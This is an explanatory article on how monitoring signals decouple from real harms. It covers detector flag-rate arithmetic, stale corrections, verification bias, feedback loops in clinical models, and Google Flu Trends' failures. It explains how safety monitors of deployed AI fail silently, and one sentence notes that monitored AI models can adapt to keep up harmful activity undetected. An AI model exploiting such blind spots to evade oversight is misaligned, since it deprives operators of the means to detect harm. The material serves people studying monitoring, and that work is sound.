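# How Monitoring Signals for Deployed Systems Stop Tracking the Harms They Were Meant to Measure

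## What a monitoring signal is and what it means for it to decouple

A monitoring signal is a quantity that the operator of a deployed system routinely records and treats as evidence about a harm. A harm is a real-world outcome that the operator wants to know about or prevent, such as a user getting hurt or a customer losing money to a scammer. Operators rarely see these outcomes and instead look at dashboard charts of things like how many messages a filter flagged this week or how many users complained.

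In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. They argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because controlled tests leave out the variety of real use and because an AI model can respond differently to the same input.

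Most monitoring signals are proxies, measures that stand in for something harder to observe. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the harm it stands in for. A signal decouples when its level or movement stops reflecting that of the harm.

### From a harmful event to a number on a dashboard

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. He read in a response from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that bromide can replace chloride. For three months he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide is toxic in such amounts. He went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital.

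Suppose OpenAI wanted a weekly count of people whom its chatbot had helped to poison themselves. For this man to be included, the harm would have to leave a trace, a log would have to keep the trace, a detector would have to flag it, and the flag would have to go into the count. Somebody would then have to read the count.

The harm happened in the man's home, where OpenAI could not see it. The trace available to OpenAI was a conversation about replacing chloride. It was a poor trace because it came before anybody was ill, and a student or someone with a cleaning job could have typed much the same question. A complaint from the man would have been a better trace, but he could hardly have made one, since he blamed his neighbour.

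Someone then has to keep the trace. Conversations can be unavailable because users delete them, privacy promises rule out inspecting them, or people reach the model through another company's app. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitoring system can see, and operators often don't know what theirs is. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they could not tell who was using which AI tools on personal devices. Eichenberger and colleagues faced the same problem from outside the company, because they never had the man's chat log and could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they put a similar question to an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning.

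A detector is a classifier, rule or human reviewer that marks an event as harmful or not. A detector that looks for talk of suicide would most likely not flag a question about table salt. OpenAI has acknowledged that even signs of self-harm can be subtle, spread over several messages, or buried in otherwise ordinary chat.

A prevalence is the share of units, such as users or messages, that are flagged. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and about 0.01% of messages. The first figure is seven times the second even though both describe the same problem, so a prevalence means very little without its unit.

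Finally, a person looks at the number and decides whether to worry. Some of the NIST participants said it was unclear what to do about an anomaly. Readers could also misinterpret the number. If a software update stopped half the conversations from reaching the log, the number would fall, and readers could assume that the fall meant success.

This man's case became known through a hospital and then a medical journal instead. Nobody can tell from his case alone how many similar ones there were.

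### Why operators use proxies at all

Because events can be lost in so many places, measuring the harm directly would be better, but operators mostly can't. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 15 of which reported trouble getting "ground truth", the engineers' term for the correct answer or the real outcome. It arrives late or never, or someone's corrective action removes it. Operators therefore watch substitutes, such as shifts in the statistics of the inputs, scores from automated evaluators, response times and error rates.

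Delay alone can make direct measurement useless for daily work. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said that feedback on live data always came at least two weeks late. Some harms, such as slow poisoning, take even longer to appear.

Rarity also makes some harms hard to measure. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a reviewer who picks messages at random will read about 10,000 for each one found. Using a detector avoids that reading but introduces new errors. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

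Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. Expert judgement is also expensive. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its work on mental health, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 model responses. But the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

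Acting on a signal can remove the evidence needed to check whether it was right. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was fraud. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where an AI system's recommendation may change the outcome that doctors would use to check it. The review describes one workaround, in which Coombs and colleagues used a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, then compared them with the output of an image-reading AI. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so the hospital has to check the language model too.

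Proxies can still be useful, but operators need to check them from time to time against a reference measurement, which is a separate and more direct measurement of the harm. There is little sign that operators do this often. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine included an evaluation in live production.

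### Three kinds of mismatch

Some signals never tracked the harm at all. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models worked through a long series of tasks with the earlier dialogue still in view. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 61% of answers right in the first five turns and 8% in turns 81 to 100. Over the same period, a "stability" score, which one might mistake for a measure of quality, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a model can be very stable while giving mostly wrong answers.

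This kind of mismatch may be common. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles. The paper treats harm as something people experience at the end of a sequence. A measure captures some attribute of the system, the attribute drifts out of bounds and creates a hazard, and the hazard may lead to harm. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, while only a quarter assessed the interaction between users and outputs. Many had little connection to where people experience the harm. These measures come from research papers, though, and companies may well choose different ones for their own dashboards.

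Other signals tracked the harm at first and then stopped, which is decoupling in the strict sense. The blood tests of the man with bromide poisoning are a small example. His hospital measured chloride with a common electrode method that works well on ordinary blood, but high levels of bromide also raise the reading. His chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, above the normal range of 98 to 108. The method was unchanged, but the bromide in his blood made the reading unreliable. Mass spectrometry, the reference measurement in this case, found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, against an upper reference limit of 7.3.

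The mildest mismatch is a signal that still moves with the harm but shows the wrong level. For example, a detector might catch one in five harmful conversations every month and flag nothing by mistake. Its count would be a fifth of the true number, but if the harm doubled, the count would double too. That is enough to tell whether the problem is getting worse, but not to decide how many counsellors to hire. The trend is reliable only while the share caught stays the same, so if that share drifts to one in ten, the signal has decoupled.

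These problems need different remedies. An operator should drop a signal that never tracked the harm. A signal that is consistently too high or too low needs only a correction factor. A decoupled signal may have passed a sound check last year, so only a new check can detect the problem.

### Silent and visible failure

The doctors soon recognized that the chloride reading was faulty. They routinely subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, which normally gives a positive result. Here the result was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21, so they looked for a substance that mimics chloride.

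Silent decoupling is decoupling that nothing on the operator's own dashboard reveals. The signal stays within its usual range, so no alarm fires and nobody has a reason to look. A monitor that crashes is a much smaller problem, because the chart goes blank, an engineer gets a message, and everybody knows the measurement is missing until the monitor is repaired.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, explains one common way this happens. Standard monitoring tools count a request as a success if the server returns an "OK" code within an acceptable time, even if the response is nonsense. Naveed and colleagues describe the same pattern in machine learning generally, where a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates.

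### "Evaluation blindness"

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to define silent failure mathematically. Let *s* be the state of a system and *M* the set of measurements its operator has deployed. Each measurement has a reference distribution, roughly the values it takes while the system is working properly. Bajaj defines a function δ(*s*, *M*), which equals 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its reference distribution and 0 otherwise. A system that is failing while δ = 0 is evaluation-blind.

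Blindness, where the system is failing and no alarm would fire, can be incidental or structural. Let *M\** be every measurement that the operator could compute from the signals available. Blindness is incidental if δ(*s*, *M*) = 0 but δ(*s*, *M\**) = 1, so that a monitor nobody has installed would have caught the failure. It is structural if δ(*s*, *M\**) = 0 as well, in which case the operator needs a new kind of measurement. In the bromide case, missing a logged question about replacing chloride would be incidental, since someone could write a filter for dangerous substitutions. Not knowing that the man then ate bromide for three months is structural, because no analysis of the chat logs could reveal it unless he mentioned it.

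In practice, structural blindness can be hard to distinguish from the lack of a monitor that could have been installed. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a software library for training language models, that corrupted the training while the usual curves looked healthy. But Bajaj also lists an audit of certain ratios inside the calculation as a way to catch the bug, and that sounds like a monitor somebody could have installed.

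The definition has two larger gaps when applied to decoupling. It describes a system at a single moment, so it cannot distinguish a signal that never tracked the harm from one that used to. It also doesn't cover a signal that rises and falls with the harm but misstates its level. In addition, the definition requires a reference distribution from a time when the system was healthy. If the harm was present from the first day, it is part of the baseline.

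Bajaj also found that 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This is thin evidence for any general rate. The incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings, press reports and similar sources, which favour severe cases. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second annotator agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample, but checked only the type of failure, not whether the incidents were silent. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation machinery itself, a class that is silent by definition. Without that class, the figure is 14 of 31 (45%).

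The difference between types of failure looks more reliable, though the numbers are small. None of the four public infrastructure failures was silent, and their median time to detection was two hours. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, and the median time to detection for all 13 was 72 hours.

### How signals come loose

The inputs to a detector can change while the detector stays the same, as happened to Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches. A policy can define a harm so narrowly that the count covers only part of it. An operator can change what counts or how people report it, which can change the number even when the harm stays the same. Once a company rewards its staff or software for a better number, the number can improve without any reduction in harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The people or AI models being monitored can also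 adapt and continue the harmful activity in a form that the detector does not flag.

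## How harm can double while the flag count stays level

A detector's flag count is the number of harmful events it catches plus the number of harmless events it flags by mistake. The operator sees only the total. If harm becomes more common while the detector gets worse at catching it, the total can stay the same.

### The flag-rate equation

Take a company that runs every conversation with its chatbot through a detector. Let *p* be the prevalence of harm, in this case the share of conversations that are harmful. Let *Se* be the detector's sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and *Sp* its specificity, the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. The harmful conversations that the detector catches make up *p* · *Se* of the total. Harmless conversations make up 1 − *p*, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − *Sp* of those. The flag rate *A*, the share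 of all conversations that get a flag, is therefore

*A* = *p* · *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

Epidemiologists have long used this equation for screening tests, with patients in place of conversations. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and showed how to adjust it.

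The equation holds only if every conversation reaches the detector. If only a share *c* of the harmful conversations reaches it, the first term shrinks to *p* · *c* · *Se*. The second term shrinks in the same way with the share of harmless conversations that reach the detector. The two shares may differ because someone planning a fraud has more reason than a student with homework to pick an app that keeps no logs.

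### A million conversations a week

Suppose the chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The detector flags 800 of the harmful conversations and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so the dashboard shows 1,799 flags.

Some months later, 2,000 conversations a week are harmful, but sensitivity has fallen to 40%, so the detector still catches 800. It wrongly flags 998 of the 998,000 harmless conversations, and the dashboard shows 1,798 flags. Chance alone would move a count of this size by about 40 from one week to the next, so a difference of one gives nobody a reason to investigate. Meanwhile, the number of harmful conversations the detector misses each week has risen from 200 to 1,200.

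If the company has people who review the flagged conversations, they may not notice that harm has doubled. They can measure precision, the share of flagged conversations that are in fact harmful, which is *p* · *Se* divided by *A*. That is 800 out of 1,799 in the first week and 800 out of 1,798 in the later one, or 44.5% both times. Even if the reviewers read every flagged conversation and never make a mistake, they will find 800 real cases a week, as before. They might notice if one kind of case vanished from their queue, but if the detector now misses more of every kind, all the evidence is in conversations that nobody reads.

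According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the operator of a live safety classifier may take days or weeks to discover that its accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80%.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated one way a detector could break. In many systems, a language model turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simple classifier uses those numbers to label the text. When the company updates the language model, the embedding of the same text can change, but the classifier was built for the old embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues trained such a classifier to spot toxic comments and then added random noise to the embeddings. Its ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%. (ROC-AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 50% is no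 better than chance.) Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. Confidence depends on a comment's distance from the classifier's dividing line, and the noise pushed many comments far across that line.

The noise was artificial, and the paper warns that real updates may behave differently. The paper says the noise turned the embedding by about one degree, but its formula adds independent noise to each of roughly 900 numbers, which may have turned it by closer to 30 degrees. In live traffic, a detector reduced to guessing would probably also be noticeable because it would flag far too many or far too few conversations. A partial loss of sensitivity with specificity intact, as in the example, is harder to notice.

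Falling coverage can produce the same numbers even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose sensitivity stays at 80%, but half of the 2,000 harmful conversations move to an app outside the company's logs. The detector catches 800 of the 1,000 that remain, and the total flag count is again 1,798. A test on logged conversations would not reveal the problem, because the detector still catches 80% of the harmful conversations in the logs.

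### Correcting the count, and why the correction goes stale

If the company knows its detector's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the flag-rate equation for *p*:

*p* = (*A* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model does the grading, with sensitivity and specificity measured on human-labelled examples.

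In the first week of the example, the formula gives exactly the right answer. The flag rate is 0.001799, so *p* = 0.000799 / 0.799 = 0.001, or 1,000 harmful conversations. In the later week, the flag rate is 0.001798. If the company still uses the old sensitivity of 80%, it gets 0.000798 / 0.799, or about 999 harmful conversations, when the true number is 2,000. An outdated correction is arguably worse than none, since people will trust the number more after a statistician has adjusted it. With the current sensitivity of 40%, the formula gives the correct result, 0.000798 / 0.399 = 0.002.

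Studying the flags more closely doesn't help. There is one equation, and *p*, *Se* and *Sp* are all unknown unless someone measures them separately. Even with specificity fixed at 99.9%, very different situations lead to almost the same dashboard:

| Harmful conversations | Sensitivity | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Total flags | Precision | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
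| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 999 | 1,799 | 44.5% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 998 | 1,798 | 44.5% | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 800 | 996 | 1,796 | 44.5% | 3,200 |
| 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 992 | 1,792 | 44.6% | 7,200 |

People who use the estimator know about this condition. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) requires estimates of sensitivity and specificity that are "transportable" from the validation study to the population of interest. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, relies on "constant test characteristics". That assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test, at least over a few months, but less reasonable for a chatbot detector when the users, their slang and the chatbot itself keep changing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a company can reuse an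 AI judge's calibration for a different model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models.

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is the rate at which the detector flags harmful conversations minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close. If they are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about *p*.

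*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed system in roughly this state. An AI agent takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and an automated gate passes or fails each test conversation. In one batch of 100 generated conversations, the gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could detect only crashes and failures of a few hard-coded checks, so its sensitivity to other defects was zero. It also raised no false alarms, so the estimator becomes zero divided by zero.

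The language model that graded the conversations had detected many of the problems. In one set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But nobody had connected its output to the gate, so a better language model would not have changed the count.

### Small changes in specificity

Because the harm in the example is rare, more than half of the flags are false even at 99.9% specificity. If specificity slips to 99.8%, the detector wrongly flags 1,998 harmless conversations instead of 999. Total flags rise by more than half, from 1,799 to 2,798, with no change in harm. At the original specificity, the same rise would take about 1,250 more harmful conversations.

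The count can therefore go up while harm goes down. Suppose harmful conversations fall from 1,000 to 500 a week, sensitivity stays at 80%, and specificity falls to 99.8%. The detector catches 400 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1,999 harmless ones, so flags rise by a third, to 2,399. In this case, reviewers could notice that something had changed, because precision falls from 44.5% to about 17%.

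They would have no such clue if the company had repaired its detector. In the bad week, there were 2,000 harmful conversations and the detector's sensitivity was 40%. If engineers bring sensitivity back to 80% and the number of harmful conversations happens to fall to 1,500, the detector catches 1,200 of them and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Flags rise from 1,798 to about 2,200 and precision rises to 55%, so the problem looks worse on the dashboard even though harm has fallen.

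Correcting for false flags requires a very precise estimate of specificity. In a survey in East Africa described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Using those values, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence was 2.4%, less than half the raw figure.

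But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%. If a second had tested positive, it would have been −1%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues report a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into the same limit when it used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%. If the model marked fewer than 3.2% of a group of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative number, which the study replaced with zero. The chatbot's flag rate is only 0.18%, so a specificity figure based on 94 examples would be useless for it. Even 10,000 labelled harmless conversations would produce only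 about ten false flags, and with so few, the company's estimated range for the 1,000 harmful conversations would be roughly 200 to 1,800.

### When only flagged cases get a label

To keep its estimates of sensitivity and specificity current, the company needs to know which conversations were truly harmful. Reviewers' verdicts provide this information, but mostly for flagged conversations. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias," which arises when the result of a first test affects who gets the definitive one.

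*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Doctors usually send patients who test positive for angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries that establishes whether they have the disease. They usually don't send those who test negative, so nobody learns how many of them have it. The resulting bias has been widespread even among specialists in testing. In one review, 31 of 33 diagnostic studies of coronary artery disease had this bias.

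In the extreme case, where reviewers read every flagged conversation and no others, they know of only the 800 harmful conversations that the detector caught. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 100% in both the good week and the bad one. The proactive rate that social media companies publish can mislead in a similar way.

Labelling a few unflagged conversations doesn't remove the bias if the company simply pools all the labels. Suppose reviewers also read a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, about 10,000 a week. In the first week they would find about two of the 200 missed cases, and sensitivity would seem to be 800 out of 802, or 99.8%. In the later week they would find about 12 of 1,200, for an apparent sensitivity of 800 out of 812, or 98.5%. True sensitivity has halved, but the measured figure has fallen by only about one percentage point. Measured specificity is too low, at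 about 91% instead of 99.9%, because the pool includes all the flagged harmless conversations but only 1% of the unflagged ones.

Counting each unflagged conversation in the sample 100 times easily corrects the arithmetic, which is why sampling unflagged traffic is the usual remedy. But the estimate then depends heavily on the few missed cases found in the sample. If there are two, finding one more or one fewer changes the estimated number of missed cases by 100. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the standard corrections break down when there are few false negatives.

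### When acting on a flag prevents the harm

Instead of relying on reviewers, the company could wait to see whether an injury follows a flagged conversation. But if staff act on the flag and no injury follows, the company can't tell whether they prevented one or the flag was wrong. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment has the same problem.

Suppose each of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the first week would have led to an injury if no one had stepped in. The detector catches 800 of them, and staff act on those and prevent 600 injuries. The company later counts 400 injuries, 200 of them after a flag. These outcomes put the detector's sensitivity at 50% and its precision at 11%, though the true figures were 80% and 44.5%. Both measured figures would fall further if staff prevented more of the flagged injuries.

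Hospitals have this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated what would happen if doctors acted on the alerts from one such published model. When the model raised an alert for a patient with no recorded treatment, the simulation changed the record to "treated" with a certain probability. If that patient had later deteriorated, it erased the bad outcome with another probability, to represent treatment that worked. Ansari and colleagues then scored the unchanged model against the altered records.

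The model's AUROC was 0.86 on the original records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, it fell to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. AUROC can fall that low because doctors save the patients with high risk scores, leaving most bad outcomes among patients with low scores. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across alert thresholds, fell from 0.36 to 0.00.

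The lowest figures come from settings in which doctors treat nearly every patient with an alert and the treatment nearly always works. No hospital achieves this. But in a separate simulation by Ansari and colleagues, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and measured precision by about 65% when the chance of treatment rose by only 16 percentage points.

Hospital records provide some evidence of this. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) found that haemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance at King's College Hospital in London, while age was a far stronger predictor. The paper attributes this to effective treatment, which doctors can't provide for age. This is plausible, but the comparison can't show how well haemoglobin would have predicted death without treatment.

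Acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for one group of patients, so the hospital withholds the machine, more of them die, and the deaths seem to confirm the prediction. If engineers retrain the model on the new records, it may then predict 0%. Measured accuracy can therefore fall because a model is helping, or stay steady while it does harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* also concludes.

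Sometimes acting on a prediction leaves no outcome to check it against. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models on Stanford hospital data to flag blood tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them. A skipped test has no result, and the tests doctors still run are the ones that are hard to predict. In simulated use, the AUROC measured on those remaining tests was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to switch off a model that works.

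Corbin and colleagues recovered the right answer by withholding a random share of the alerts and giving extra weight to the test results from those cases. This is easy to accept when the only harm is an unnecessary blood test. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding warnings about deteriorating patients could endanger those patients once doctors rely on the warnings. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the additional treatment prevented and adding those back in. This worked well in their simulations, but a hospital would need to know how effective the treatment is, which is uncertain for many treatments.

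## Google Flu Trends: a signal whose inputs changed

Google Flu Trends was a public website that used Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008 and closed it in August 2015. It is a good case for studying decoupling because a government agency measured nearly the same thing throughout, so anyone could check the site's estimates against the agency's figures.

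The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from nearly 3,000 health-care providers on the share of their outpatient visits that were for "influenza-like illness", meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figures take one to two weeks to appear, while Google's estimates took about a day. Doctor visits are also a proxy for flu infections, since most infections are too mild to need a doctor and other viruses cause the same symptoms. But Google built its model to predict the CDC's figure, so it is fair to judge the model by that figure.

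### From 50 million searches to 45

Google's engineers started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the US. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like flu. Then they tested how well each query alone could reproduce the CDC's figures for nine regions between 2003 and 2007. Each region had 128 usable weeks, for a total of 1,152 data points.

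The engineers ranked the queries by fit and found that the top 45, added together, worked best. Let *Q* be the share of searches that match one of those 45 queries, and *I* the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. The model was

logit(*I*) = *α* · logit(*Q*) + *ε*

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is the log-odds of *p*, *α* is a single coefficient for all nine regions, and *ε* is the error. When both shares are small, doubling the flu searches always multiplies the estimate by about the same factor, whether or not the people searching are ill.

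The model had an average correlation of 0.97 across the regions on 42 later weeks that the engineers had set aside. They warned that worried but healthy people might inflate the estimates, and that the system should not replace ordinary surveillance.

This test could not reveal two weaknesses. With 50 million candidates and so few data points, some queries will match the flu season by coincidence. Basketball season also falls in winter, so "high school basketball" was among the top 100 queries, though not among the 45. The CDC also published no figures outside the flu season, so the engineers had left those weeks out and had never checked the model against a summer.

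### The missed wave of 2009

A new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of each outbreak by estimating a normal seasonal baseline and adding up the illness above it. For the spring wave, the excess in Google's national estimates was 3% of the excess in the CDC's figures. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

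Google's own assessment sounds quite different. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a paper by three Google employees and one from the CDC, concluded that the model had performed well before and during the pandemic. The two papers used the same model and the same official data, but their results depend heavily on which weeks they covered and what they measured:

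| Period in 2009 | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March to 31 December | Correlation (*r*) | 0.91 | Cook and colleagues |
| 29 March to 2 August, minus two weeks | Correlation (*r*) | 0.29 | Cook and colleagues |
| 26 April to 1 August | *R*² | 0.91 | Olson and colleagues |
| Spring wave | Google's excess illness divided by the CDC's | 0.03 | Olson and colleagues |

*R*² is the square of the correlation here, so the third row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, far above the 0.29 for roughly the same wave. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of "tremendous media attention". Doctor visits jumped in those same weeks, so the exclusion probably removed most of the movement that the two series had in common. Health officials also most needed an estimate in those weeks, though there is a case for excluding them because the news was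 driving searches.

The correlation of 0.91 for the whole pandemic mostly reflects the second wave, in the autumn. Cook and colleagues explain that illness varied over a wider range in that wave, so it had more influence on the overall correlation. They also report that the model's typical error (the root mean square error) tripled, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with good performance.

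Google's employees could see from the search logs what had gone wrong with the inputs. Searches about flu complications and their symptoms, such as the misspelled "pnumonia", made up 48% of the original model's search volume, while queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track doctor visits closely, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level implied by their past relationship to those visits. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer, and that searches about complications had become less common. "Swine flu" was a popular query, but the model could not use it because the query had no history of matching flu seasons.

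On 24 September 2009 Google switched to a new model, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 queries, and searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of its query volume, up from 8%. It followed the autumn wave closely, with an *R*² of 0.98, but still captured only 74% of the national excess.

Google also replaced the old estimates with what the new model would have produced. This raised the estimated excess for spring 2009 from 3% of the official figure to 94%, so the chart that October appeared to show that the system had caught the pandemic's first wave. In New York City, even the new model recovered only 28% of the excess, although it was built using data from that wave.

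### Two years of overestimates

Google Flu Trends' next failure was to overestimate flu. Its estimates were higher than the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated that 2.86% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, almost two-thirds more than the 1.74% the CDC reported.

The gap became obvious the following winter. For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56% and the official figure was 4.52%. Over the 2012/13 season, Olson and colleagues found that Google's excess was 2.68 times the CDC's. The CDC called the season "moderately severe", but by Google's estimates it was by far the worst in more than a decade.

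*Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's account of the failure, describes the system's main goals as identifying the start and peak of the flu season, with the number of cases secondary. The system did badly on the start and peak too. By Olson and colleagues' measure, its national estimates put the start of both the 2011/12 and 2012/13 seasons eight weeks early, and the 2012/13 peak three weeks late.

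None of this required access to Google's data, because the CDC publishes its figures every week and Google's estimates were free to download. In *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, Winstein (2013) plotted the two series together using data from 26 January 2013. The chart shows a gap of 6.3 percentage points for the week ending 19 January.

Google reviewed the model after each season, but Copeland and colleagues (2013) explain that it left the model unchanged because the 2009 version had done well in the following years. Other accounts from Google contradict this. Cook and colleagues (2011) wrote that Google updated its models every year, and a Google blog post, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), also described yearly retraining. The 2013 account is probably correct for the US model, because it is more specific and gives a reason.

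### Why the correlation stayed high

In the season when Google's excess was 2.68 times too large, the *R*² between its weekly estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.90. *R*² can be high despite such an error because correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or height. If an estimate equals *a* + *b* times the true figure, the correlation is 1 for any *a* and any positive *b*.

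If the official figure is 2%, 4% and 6% in three successive weeks, estimates of 4%, 8% and 12% correlate with it perfectly, and so do estimates of 2.1%, 2.2% and 2.3%. The second set would lead a health department to think that flu was barely increasing. Something close to this happened in New York City in spring 2009, when *R*² was 0.78 but the slope was 0.05, so Google's estimate rose by 0.05 percentage points for each percentage point of real increase.

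Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, compared Flu Trends with a naive baseline that repeats the CDC's figure from the week before. In 2012/13 the two correlated almost equally with the truth (0.926 for Flu Trends and 0.924 for the baseline), but Flu Trends' root mean square error was about 4.5 times as large.

A fixed correction factor would not have fixed Flu Trends' errors. The ratio of Google's national excess to the CDC's was 0.03 in spring 2009, 0.74 that autumn and 2.68 in 2012/13. A correction based on any one of these outbreaks would have made the estimate for at least one of the others worse. Within a season, the signal rose and fell at roughly the right times, but comparisons between seasons were badly wrong.

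### Three explanations for the overestimates

Copeland and colleagues at Google hypothesised that the system erred because heavy news coverage of the 2012/13 flu season led worried people to search for flu. The system had "spike detectors" to remove sudden surges, but Google had built them for news stories that drive searches for three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season.

Direct evidence shows that publicity can change the signal. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, Google saw traffic on that query rise immediately. Google also reports observing a long surge in several flu queries in 2012/13, but the claim that the news caused it is an inference from timing.

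Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt Google's explanation that heavy news coverage inflated the estimates. The estimates were already about 65% too high at the start of 2012, before the heavy coverage. Google's chart of news volume also seems to begin only in 2010, so it leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005/06 and the swine flu scare of 2009, when the 2009 model did fairly well. The argument about 2011/12 is strong, but the one about earlier scares is weaker than it looks. Google fitted the 2009 model to data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu, so only the autumn of 2009 was a real test.

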